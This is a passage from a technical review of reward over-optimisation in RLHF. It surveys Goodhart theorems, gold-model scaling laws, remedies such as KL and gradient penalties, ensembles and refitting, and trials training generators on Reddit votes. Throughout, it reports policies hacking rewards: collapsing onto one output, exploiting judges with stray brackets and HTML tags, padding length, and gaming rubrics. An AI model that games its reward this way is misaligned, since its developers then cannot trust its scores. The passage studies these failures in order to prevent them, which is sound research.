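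$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(g,r).$$

Weakening the penalty helps as long as the reward model's score and true quality have a positive covariance across the current policy's drafts for the article, and it does harm once that covariance turns negative. A reward model's scores can correlate strongly with real votes among the reference model's drafts but negatively among the drafts of a policy trained against it.

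### When the KL penalty fails

The penalty grows only with the logarithm of a probability ratio. If a few texts have enormous rewards, a policy can write them slightly more often and gain a great deal for a small charge. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can defeat the penalty completely when the reward has a *heavy tail*, meaning that

$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,P(R>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }t>0 .$$

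A reward distribution has a heavy tail if extreme rewards become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve falls. If the rewards of the reference model's texts have a heavy tail and a finite mean, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. If the true objective has a light tail, it can't rise appreciably at so small a divergence, so almost all the extra reward is error.

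Suppose the reward is the raw predicted count, and a share 1/v² of the reference model's titles have a predicted count above v. One title in ten billion then has a predicted count above 100,000. If the policy writes titles from that group one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before, the average reward rises from 2 to about 200, while the KL divergence is only about 0.015. If the predictions for that group are wrong, the policy has gained almost nothing in real votes. With log votes as the reward, the same change would raise the average only from 0.50 to 0.51.

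Raw predicted votes could well meet the theorem's condition. If their logarithms follow a normal distribution, the counts are lognormal, which is heavy-tailed. The logarithms are light-tailed whether the counts are lognormal or have the 1/v² tail, but a light tail doesn't make every β safe. With the 1/v² tail, the normalising sum in the exponential tilt is infinite for any β of 0.5 or less, so the penalised objective has no upper limit. With normally distributed logarithms, the sum is finite and the objective is bounded at every β.

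A language model can write only finitely many texts of limited length, so no reward has an infinite tail. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward heavy-tailed if it behaves that way over the range that matters. They tested two reward models fitted to human or AI preferences, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. Writing the best sequence they found one per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. They did not test a reward model fitted to votes, whose tail would depend on the target its designers chose.

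The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A title with a probability of one in ten billion would almost certainly not appear in a run of 2 million texts. Ordinary training is more likely to find titles that the reward model overrates and the reference model already writes occasionally.

Light tails alone do not guarantee a good result. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true value and error are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true value rises without limit as β approaches zero. They doubt that independence holds in practice, and unbiased errors are not enough. In their variant of the earlier example, the reward model makes large errors on texts within one standard deviation of average quality and none on the rest. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores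 go almost entirely to overrated ordinary texts. Selecting harder therefore never raises the average quality of the selected texts more than one standard deviation above the overall average.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) examine how strictly one can select on a measure before it stops being informative about the goal. If the errors are independent and normal, the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the errors have a thicker power-law tail than the goal, the correlation can become negative. As a rough limit for thick-tailed errors, they suggest that at an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive, and that selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. DialogRPT, the Reddit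 model in the earlier section, ranked replies with a correlation of 0.295. Selecting its top-ranked replies would be far from safe if its errors had such a tail, but they may be closer to normal.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. Let the goal have variance a, the error variance b, and the two covariance c. If both are normal, then for a high threshold m,

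$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M>m]\;\approx\;\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m .$$

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which keeps the fraction positive, so the goal rises as selection becomes stricter. That assumption may fail if the goal is reader benefit rather than votes. Suppose exaggeration wins votes but misleads readers, so that a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. The fraction is then −0.25, and every extra point of predicted popularity lowers benefit by a quarter of a point, even without a heavy tail. Designers could detect this by measuring benefit directly, but a vote archive doesn't record it. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed example in which large errors accompany poor outcomes and the goal falls to its minimum as the score rises.

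### When a proxy is safe to maximise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for rewards that are safe to increase by any change of policy. They call two rewards *hackable* if some change of policy raises the average of one and lowers the average of the other. They prove that two rewards avoid this over all policies that choose at random among possible outputs only if the rewards rank every policy in the same order or one of them is constant.

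This is stricter than ranking every text correctly. If three titles reliably get 1, 30 and 200 votes, a reward model can rank them correctly and still wrongly score a policy that always writes the second above one that alternates between the first and third.

| Policy | Average log votes | Average votes |
|---|---|---|
| Always the 30-vote title | 3.40 | 30 |
| Half 1-vote, half 200-vote titles | 2.65 | 100.5 |

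Log votes and raw votes rank the titles identically, but they rank these two policies in opposite orders. By this definition, even a perfect predictor of log votes is hackable if the designers want as many votes as possible. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. If the choice is restricted to finitely many policies, there are always some safe proxies that are not equivalent to the true reward. For text, the theorem rules out an unconditional guarantee, but it doesn't show how likely training is to make things worse.

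*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a weaker standard that suits a learned reward better. A proxy qualifies if it correlates positively with the true reward on the outputs of a base policy, here the reference model. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. The paper proves a lower bound on the gain in true reward that depends on the correlation, the gain in proxy reward and the chi-squared divergence from the base policy.

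Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the bound by considering every true reward consistent with a given correlation κ and planning for the worst. With both rewards scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the reference model's texts, and p standing for the policy's average proxy reward,

$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\kappa\,p-\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-p^2}.$$

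The first term is the gain that the correlation would predict. The second is the largest loss that everything the proxy misses could cause. For best-of-n sampling with normally distributed scores, one can calculate the smallest correlation at which this bound rules out a net loss.

| Drafts per article | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.93 |

In the example with independent errors, the correlation was 0.71, and the top-scoring of 100 titles was 1.77 standard deviations better than average. The worst-case bound does not guarantee any improvement in that case. The two results differ only because they make different assumptions about the errors, and designers seldom know which assumptions hold.

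Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising the square root of the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence. If a policy always writes one title that the reference model would write once in 100 million attempts, its KL divergence is 18.4, while the square root of its chi-squared divergence is 10,000. The new penalty is therefore much larger for policies that collapse onto rare texts. The result still doesn't guarantee that the true reward can improve. Liu and colleagues point out that a correlation on the reference model's outputs places no limit on the true reward of outputs that model never produces. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so the bound formally applies to nearly all texts, but it is too weak to be useful for the rarest ones.

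The theory also requires a correlation among machine-written drafts, which prediction studies rarely report. For choosing titles, the correlation should hold among drafts for the same article. Fein and colleagues came fairly close to measuring this in a test with paid readers that compared machine-written stories for the same prompt.

Designers could collect true scores for some drafts and correct the reward model before optimising. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, bound the loss from using a corrected reward r in place of the true reward h. In the notation used here,

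$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\beta}\;C\;\mathrm{Var}_{\rho}(h-r).$$

The designers draw the texts they check from the distribution ρ, and the variance is that of the remaining error on those texts. The *coverage factor* C is the largest ratio of a text's probability under any policy that optimisation might produce to its probability under ρ. If the designers check only ordinary drafts, C can be very large.

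Their simplest model shows why. The reference model writes good titles 99.9 per cent of the time and one of 100 bad titles the rest of the time. Good titles have a true value of 0 and bad ones −1, but the reward model gives good titles a score of 0 and bad ones +1. Its mean squared error is only 0.004, so it looks very accurate. The optimal policy writes bad titles 0.3 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 96 per cent of the time at β = 0.1.

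In that model, a correction fixes only the exact titles that somebody has checked. At β = 0.1, after 71,000 checks on ordinary drafts, the optimised policy would still write bad titles more than 70 per cent of the time, with 95 per cent confidence. About 1,500 checks are enough if the designers sample more heavily from the titles that optimisation might favour. A real reward model would generalise from one bad title to similar ones and probably need fewer checks. But when the true objective is real votes, checking a title means posting it on a live forum, and this sampling method requires deliberately posting many bad ones.

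## Controlled experiments on over-optimisation and its remedies

Researchers must measure true quality repeatedly during training to find the point where further optimisation starts to do harm, and human judgements are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a large reward model in place of human judges. This *gold* model can score any text immediately, so they treated its score as the true objective.

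A policy first generates pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marks the better answer in each pair. The researchers fit a smaller reward model, the proxy, to those labels. They then optimise against the proxy by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning and record the scores from both models throughout. OpenAI's gold model came from the InstructGPT project and had 6 billion parameters, while the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The team generated 100,000 comparisons and kept a tenth for testing.

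### The fitted curves

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. A larger β means an earlier and lower peak. The OpenAI team found both formulas by trying different shapes to fit the data, not by deriving them from a theory. But the team chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then successfully predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000.

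Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the gain peaks at a distance of α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling and e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. At any other distance, the share of the peak gain that remains depends only on the ratio of that distance to the peak distance.

| Distance d, relative to the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 75% | 85% |
| At the peak | 100% | 100% |
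| Twice | 0% | 61% |
| Three times | −300% | −30% |

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies could gain more from them before the decline began. More data also helped, although the team found no simple formula for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference, but training on four times as much new data gave a much better result. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

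Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so knowing what divergence is safe for one method is of little help in setting a limit for the other. The team attributes the eventual fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy fails on texts unlike those it was trained on.

The same pattern had already appeared with human judges. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, the reward model's predictions kept rising while labellers liked the summaries less, until its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. The team had trained the reward model on comparisons by paid labellers, not on Reddit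 upvotes.

### What later experiments have changed

The same rise and fall occurs with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Rafailov and colleagues, found it in methods that train a policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted those results, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern when the reward comes from a list of written criteria and the policy is given unfamiliar prompts.

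The main revision concerns data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing formula for the number of comparisons. They treat possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution and show that the gain in true reward can't exceed roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(pM)\}} .$$

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence the designers allow, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), the data can't support any further gain, and more optimisation only risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

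They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, raising M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M itself. A curve in log M fitted almost as well, and the two fits differed clearly only for the larger proxies. The trend held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

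Either way, returns diminish quickly. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises √log M by less than 10 per cent. However, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from an existing model rather than training a policy. The value of K their formula recommends would be a poor target for reinforcement learning, which needs much more divergence to achieve the same amount of optimisation.

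### Stopping early

According to the fitted curves, stopping too early does less harm than stopping too late. Without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. A run half the ideal length would achieve 85 per cent of the maximum gain, while one three times the ideal length would end below its starting point.

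Outside an experiment, the peak is hard to locate because nobody has a gold score. Designers can ask people to judge samples from several stages of the run, or look for signs of reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. This substantially improved on an ordinary run and beat a run with a KL penalty. However, GPT-4 judged both the quality of the outputs and what counted as hacking, so the result depends heavily on one model's judgements.

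Smooth average curves can also lead a team to expect a gradual decline and miss a sudden collapse. Corbitt's Hacker News policy collapsed within a short stretch of training.

### A stronger KL penalty

In OpenAI's experiments, the KL penalty worked no better than early stopping. It made the gold score level off sooner. At any given divergence, it raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, which widened the gap between them. The team warned that this finding might depend on its training settings.

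Newer results contradict it. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. They tuned each remedy's strength separately and used early stopping in every run, so any benefit from the penalty was in addition to that of early stopping. The table gives the percentage of answers that a GPT-4.1 model preferred to a reference answer.

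| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The same GPT-4.1 model had supplied the preferences for fitting the reward models, which makes it the equivalent of a gold model here.

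*Reference resets* replace the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals, so the penalty starts again from zero. In theory, the best policy after i resets is the same as the best policy under a single penalty i times weaker. But when Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, no single penalty strength matched the resets. Judged by an 8-billion-parameter gold model, its summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1 per cent of the time with resets and 62.2 per cent with an ordinary penalty. However, one of the four models they tested did slightly worse with resets.

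*Gradient regularisation* drops the KL penalty and instead maximises

$$J(\theta)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert^2 ,$$

where J is the average proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the second term. A large gradient means that a small change in the policy would change the reward a lot. Real quality seldom jumps when an answer changes slightly, so a narrow peak in the reward is more likely to be an error. The extra term steers training towards broad, flat regions.

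The approach fails if the reward model is wrong over a broad region, a limit stated in the paper. Corbitt's title about layoffs at Google may be such a case. A reward model that scores one invented layoff highly would probably score many variations on it highly too, so none of them would be a narrow peak.

Whether a KL penalty helps also depends on how easily the policy can exploit the reward. In a test on school mathematics, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters initially answered 37.5 per cent of questions correctly. Training it without a penalty against a small language model as judge cut this to 1.9 per cent, and policies exploited that judge with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. With a penalty, accuracy rose to 55.5 per cent, and with gradient regularisation to 67.8 per cent. When a program checked the answers instead, the penalty made almost no difference to this policy and lowered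 a smaller policy's accuracy from 52.1 to 44.2 per cent. A vote predictor is much more like the small judge than the program.

### Length penalties

Reward models often give higher scores to longer answers, and policies readily learn to write longer answers as a result. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO doubled the average answer length of an 8-billion-parameter model from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The paper's remedy rescales the rewards within each group so that a policy can't raise its reward by padding. With this change, answers averaged 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on a test of chat quality still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

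*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses a cruder penalty, which is zero for answers of up to 4,096 tokens and then rises linearly to 0.5 at the limit of 8,192. A 6,000-token answer therefore loses about 0.23, however good it is. The fixed slope is a guess about how length affects the reward model's scores. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and Zhu, 2025) instead fits a small model to the actual relation between length and reward, which need not be linear, and uses it to correct the reward model.

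An example based on clicks shows why designers need to know how the policy is gaining from length. *CoRe* (2026) describes a language model that rewrites search queries for a video service. Its reward was high when a relevance model matched the new query to results people had clicked, and low when the query matched results they had ignored. The policy learned to add clauses naming several things the user might have meant, because the relevance model slightly favoured shared words and the clicked results covered a wider range of meanings. The scoring system also cut off long queries before reading them, so text past the limit cost nothing. The developers multiplied the reward by

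$$\min\!\left(\frac{L_{\text{target}}}{L},\,1\right)^{\lambda},$$

where L is the query's length, and added a separate penalty for running into the limit. With λ = 1, a query twice the target length would keep half its reward.

Controlling length doesn't remove the underlying errors. Rafailov and colleagues found that a length correction changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not cure over-optimisation, and might have made it worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues more generally that correcting one bias redirects the optimisation towards others. Length is probably a minor problem for a title generator anyway. A penalty on long titles would not have prevented the eight-token title in Corbitt's run.

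### Ensembles and averaged reward models

Several reward models fitted separately will make some different mistakes, and averaging their scores cancels part of the error. If each model's error consists of a shared part with variance s² and an independent part with variance u², the average of k models has error variance

$$s^2+\frac{u^2}{k}.$$

With both variances at 0.5, averaging five models reduces the total from 1.0 to 0.6, and adding more models can't reduce it below 0.5. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of shared error. An error that raises every draft's score equally for a given prompt is harmless because it doesn't change which draft scores highest, but a policy can still exploit an error that favours some drafts over others, because averaging doesn't remove it.

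Experiments support both parts of this argument. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used the gold-model design and found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles beat single reward models, and that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final fitting. But policies still exploited the whole ensemble, because all its members made similar mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that developers often fine-tune every member from the same base model, which encourages these shared mistakes.

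Running many reward models is also slow. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tried three ways of combining them: averaging their weights to produce a single model, averaging their scores, and taking the lowest score. With reward models of 70 million parameters, neither kind of averaging clearly beat using only the latest model. At 160 million parameters, score averaging and taking the lowest score both improved markedly. These models came from successive rounds of training and had learned from different data, so the result may not apply to an ordinary ensemble.

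If every member of an ensemble were fitted to the same vote archive, they would share its confounds as well as a base model. They would all learn the same misleading patterns, such as scoring titles higher when they begin with "Introducing", and a rule that penalises disagreement between members would not detect them. Fitting the members to different forums might help with patterns peculiar to one site, but not with a bias that all the forums share.

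### Refitting with fresh labels

In 2019, Ziegler's team refitted its reward model during training. Wolf and colleagues later studied this practice in the gold-model design, using a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions and the gold model labelled pairs of its answers. The researchers then fitted a new reward model and trained a policy against it.

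In the first round, the gold score collapsed below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones or keeping the dataset at a constant size. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

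The starting policy for each round also mattered, and restarting from the original was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the latest policy, one that had already learned bad behaviours did not recover, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The drawback of restarting is that each policy has to relearn whatever the previous one did well.

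The formula from OpenAI's experiments gives a rough idea of why the gains flatten. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, its final gold score should rise by

$$\beta\,d\,\log k .$$

Going from one stage to two adds 0.69βd, while going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. The agreement is loose because the formula assumes that each stage continues from the last, which was the less successful method in the later study.

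Refitting is the only remedy here that gives the reward model new information about the policy's writing, but it is also the hardest to carry out with votes. Four rounds of 1,000 pairs of answers would mean showing a forum's readers 8,000 machine-written texts, and the scores would still depend partly on how many people saw each text and on chance in the first votes.

### Extra judges and rubrics

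Designers can add another judge instead of improving the reward model, as Corbitt did when he had a language model check his titles against the articles. In a more elaborate version, the judge uses a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. Rubrics can reward properties that votes don't measure, such as accuracy, and make it easier to see what earned a score.

Rewards from language-model judges can also be exploited. *MetaRubric* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with small GPT models as judges, then had three stronger models grade the answers, counting a criterion as met only if all three agreed. The training reward rose while the stronger judges' scores fell, largely because the training judges marked criteria as met when the answer omitted the required information.

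The grading criteria can also cause over-optimisation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorted 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded including something, while only 8.6 per cent rewarded avoiding faults or getting facts right. After training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. A policy can satisfy many inclusion criteria just by writing more. In *QUBRIC* (2026), when a model was trained on one set of rubrics, its answers grew 56 per cent longer, contained 114 per cent more hedging and more often broke rules about what to leave out. Designing the questions and criteria together avoided this, and answers improved on every type of criterion.

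*Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out criteria during training so that the policy can't rely on any one of them. This could reduce the damage from a badly written criterion, but it can't make up for a missing one. Someone using a rubric to restrain a vote predictor would need to give substantial weight to criteria such as "makes no claim the article doesn't support", a kind of criterion that existing rubrics neglect.

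### Whether accuracy predicts the result

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, because training a policy against every candidate takes a lot of compute. In OpenAI's gold-model experiments, reward models with similar held-out losses tended to be about equally robust to best-of-n sampling, whether the low loss came from a bigger model or from more data, though the team called this weak evidence.

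Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that Frick, Li and colleagues published in 2024, tested whether measures of a reward model predict how people judge the language model trained with it. The team trained copies of one language model, each with a different reward model, and visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing anonymous chatbots, voted on their answers. A reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers that people had judged was among the best predictors of how its trained model ranked. The team trained the models directly on pairs that the reward models had labelled, so the results are weaker evidence about long runs of reinforcement learning.

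*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicted how well a reward model would work in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, the result also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family, so a developer can't choose a reward model by ranking alone.

More accurate reward models do not always produce better policies, partly because accuracy measures only whether pairs of scores are in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) finds that the spread of the scores also matters. Suppose two reward models rank three titles correctly, one with scores of 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 and the other with 2, 3 and 4. They are equally accurate, but under the basic policy gradient the second gives advantages ten times as large, so the policy learns faster. GRPO removes this difference by dividing the advantages by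 the standard deviation of the scores.

A reward model can also be accurate on ordinary pairs but unreliable on the responses that optimisation produces. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that ranking the very best responses correctly is what matters. A vote predictor that easily separates a dull post from a good one may be unable to tell which of two excellent drafts is better. This may partly explain why the story model from Fein's team had only a modest advantage when it chose among machine-written stories.

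How accurate the reward model needs to be depends on the training method. Ackermann and colleagues repeated their whole procedure with three reward models of different accuracy. Gradient regularisation clearly outperformed the KL penalty when the reward model was weak, while reference resets did slightly better with the most accurate one.

### From gold models to votes

The general shape of the curve should carry over to a vote predictor, since it has appeared with several kinds of reward and more than one way of optimising, but the position of the peak probably won't. In the gold-model design, the proxy learns from the policy's own early answers, so its scores are reasonably reliable when training starts. A vote predictor is fitted to human posts, so it may be unreliable even on the generator's first drafts. The peak could then come much sooner, and if the predictor is poor enough, there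 may be no initial rise.

The labels are also cleaner than vote counts. A gold model compares two answers to the same prompt, and the label usually goes to the one with the higher score, without exception. Its input doesn't include who wrote a text, how many people read it or how others voted. Aouad's team added noise by reversing labels at random. Those errors average out over a large dataset, but the confounding in vote counts does not. The growth in peak quality with √log M is therefore probably too optimistic for an archive of votes.

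A gold model is also a language model, so it may miss the same errors as the proxy, a limitation the OpenAI team acknowledges. If both models miss a fabricated detail, the gold score will stay high after human ratings would have fallen, and over-optimisation will look milder than it is. The design also can't detect when the labels themselves differ from what the designers want, which is a central concern when the labels are upvotes and the goal is truth or benefit to readers.

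Researchers could bring the design closer to a forum by using the gold score as the chance that a simulated reader votes for a post. They could then let early votes move posts up a ranked page, fit the proxy to the final counts and optimise a policy against it. Because they would still have the gold score, they could measure how much of the decline came from exposure and herding. None of the experiments described here did this.

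## Laboratory trials of rewards learned from votes and audiences

A few research groups have trained text generators on approval from real communities or simulated audiences. They tested the generators without posting anything to a forum, usually by having another language model judge the text in place of readers. The value of each result depends on how independent the judge was of the reward used in training.

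### An upvote reward from 2022

In *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-2 models to reply to Reddit comments, using an archive of 4 million comments. The reward was 10 for a comment with a positive score and 0 for one with a negative score. The team made it binary because vote counts depend heavily on the size of a subreddit.

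Their method, ILQL, learns from the archive without generating any drafts. A value network estimates how much reward the finished comment will earn after each possible next token, and these estimates then adjust an ordinary language model's probabilities as it writes:

$$\pi(a\mid h)\;\propto\;\pi_{b}(a\mid h)\,e^{\,m\,(Q(h,a)-V(h))}.$$

Here *h* is the text so far, *a* is the next token, and π_b is the ordinary model, fine-tuned on Reddit comments. Q is the expected reward after choosing *a*, V is the expected reward before that choice, and *m* sets the strength of the adjustment. This is the exponential tilt from the theory section, applied one token at a time with *m* in place of 1/β.

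For comparison, the team tried a simpler "single-step" estimate, which predicts the reward that people's own comments eventually earned, whereas ILQL predicts what the best available continuation would earn. A separate model, fitted to held-out comments, predicted whether each generated reply would get a positive score.

| Method | Strength *m* | Predicted approval (maximum 10) | Entropy (nats) |
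|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all comments | – | 4.87 | 127.7 |
| Fine-tuning on upvoted comments only | – | 7.06 | 100.8 |
| Single-step estimate | 1 | 6.23 | 33.8 |
| Single-step estimate | 8 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| ILQL | 1 | 6.29 | 39.1 |
| ILQL | 8 | 9.05 | 1.55 |
| ILQL | 32 | 9.83 | 0.18 |

The single-step rows show severe over-optimisation on real votes. Stronger adjustment cut predicted approval from 6.23 to almost zero. ILQL avoided this, but its replies lost nearly all their variety. Their entropy, a measure of unpredictability, was 0.18 nats, equivalent to an even choice between about 1.2 replies. Fine-tuning on upvoted comments raised approval less but kept most of the variety.

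The ILQL model trained on upvotes may have given nearly the same reply to every comment, much as Corbitt's policy used one title for every article. A toxicity filter scored each reply 0, −5 or −10, and the model averaged −5.00 with no measurable spread over 1,024 test comments, so apparently every reply landed in the middle grade, "moderately toxic". Toxicity was not necessary for high predicted approval, since a model trained only to avoid toxicity still scored 9.07 on that measure.

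A second version of ILQL used the judge's own predictions as its reward and scored a perfect 10, which shows only that it could maximise that judge's score. Snell and colleagues also tried human raters, but the raters could not reliably tell which comments would get upvotes.

### KARMA: training on Reddit scores

Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, followed the standard pipeline more closely, fitting a reward model to Reddit votes and training policies against it with PPO. Their data covered about 80,000 posts and 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities. A comment counted as rewarding if its score was at least 40 per cent of its parent comment's score, so a reply to a comment with 1,000 points needed at least 400.

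This rule adjusts for community size, but it makes the label depend heavily on the parent. A reply to a comment with 2 points qualifies with a single point, which Reddit gives every new comment automatically. The reward model can therefore gain accuracy by recognising unpopular parents, which doesn't help it judge the reply. *RLNVR* (2025) instead measures engagement against each user's usual level, which should remove much of the effect of reputation. It also adds quality constraints and diversity penalties, because a model trained only on engagement may learn to write clickbait.

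The KARMA reward model is a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. It reads the post, the parent comment, some sibling replies and the candidate reply, and estimates the probability that the reply is rewarded. On held-out comments it reached an AUC of 0.75 and an accuracy of 71 per cent. Both figures were calculated over replies from different threads, so they don't measure its accuracy on replies to the same prompt.

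Scott and Roberts trained two copies of each of six models, one on ordinary chat prompts from the UltraChat dataset and the other on Reddit conversations, with the same reward model for both. The first copy could therefore learn about Reddit only through the reward.

The KL coefficient β was 0.5, which is strict for a reward between 0 and 1. Under the standard objective, the reward can rise by at most 1, so a policy with a KL divergence above 2 would score lower than the reference model. Large changes in behaviour would therefore be surprising.

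Each cell in the table gives the score before training, after training on chat prompts, and after training on Reddit.

| Model | Humour (higher is better) | Toxicity (lower is better) | Sycophancy (lower is better) | TruthfulQA (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 0.498 / 0.514 / 0.527 | 0.058 / 0.041 / 0.070 | 0.482 / 0.383 / 0.182 | −23.3 / −34.6 / −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.512 / 0.528 / 0.535 | 0.068 / 0.038 / 0.078 | 0.470 / 0.355 / 0.210 | −21.6 / −35.1 / −38.4 |
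| Llama 8B | 0.509 / 0.512 / 0.516 | 0.069 / 0.070 / 0.093 | 0.998 / 1.011 / 1.103 | −23.0 / −36.2 / −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.489 / 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.095 / 0.061 / 0.028 | 0.001 / −0.011 / 0.003 | −17.5 / −19.4 / −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.500 / 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.071 / 0.053 / 0.037 | −0.002 / −0.012 / 0.003 | −23.2 / −37.4 / −5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.499 / 0.510 / 0.515 | 0.078 / 0.039 / 0.057 | −0.003 / −0.010 / 0.002 | −26.8 / −34.9 / −21.0 |

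Humour scores rose for every model, and Scott and Roberts report that the gains are statistically significant. But half the texts in the benchmark are jokes, so guessing would score about 0.5, and the best trained model reached only 0.535. The benchmark also tests whether a model can recognise a joke, so a higher score doesn't show that the trained models write funnier replies.

Toxicity fell in five of the six models trained on chat prompts. Training on Reddit raised toxicity in the Falcon and Llama models but lowered it in all three Pythia models. A reward learned from votes therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more toxic, and the prompts used in training affect the result.

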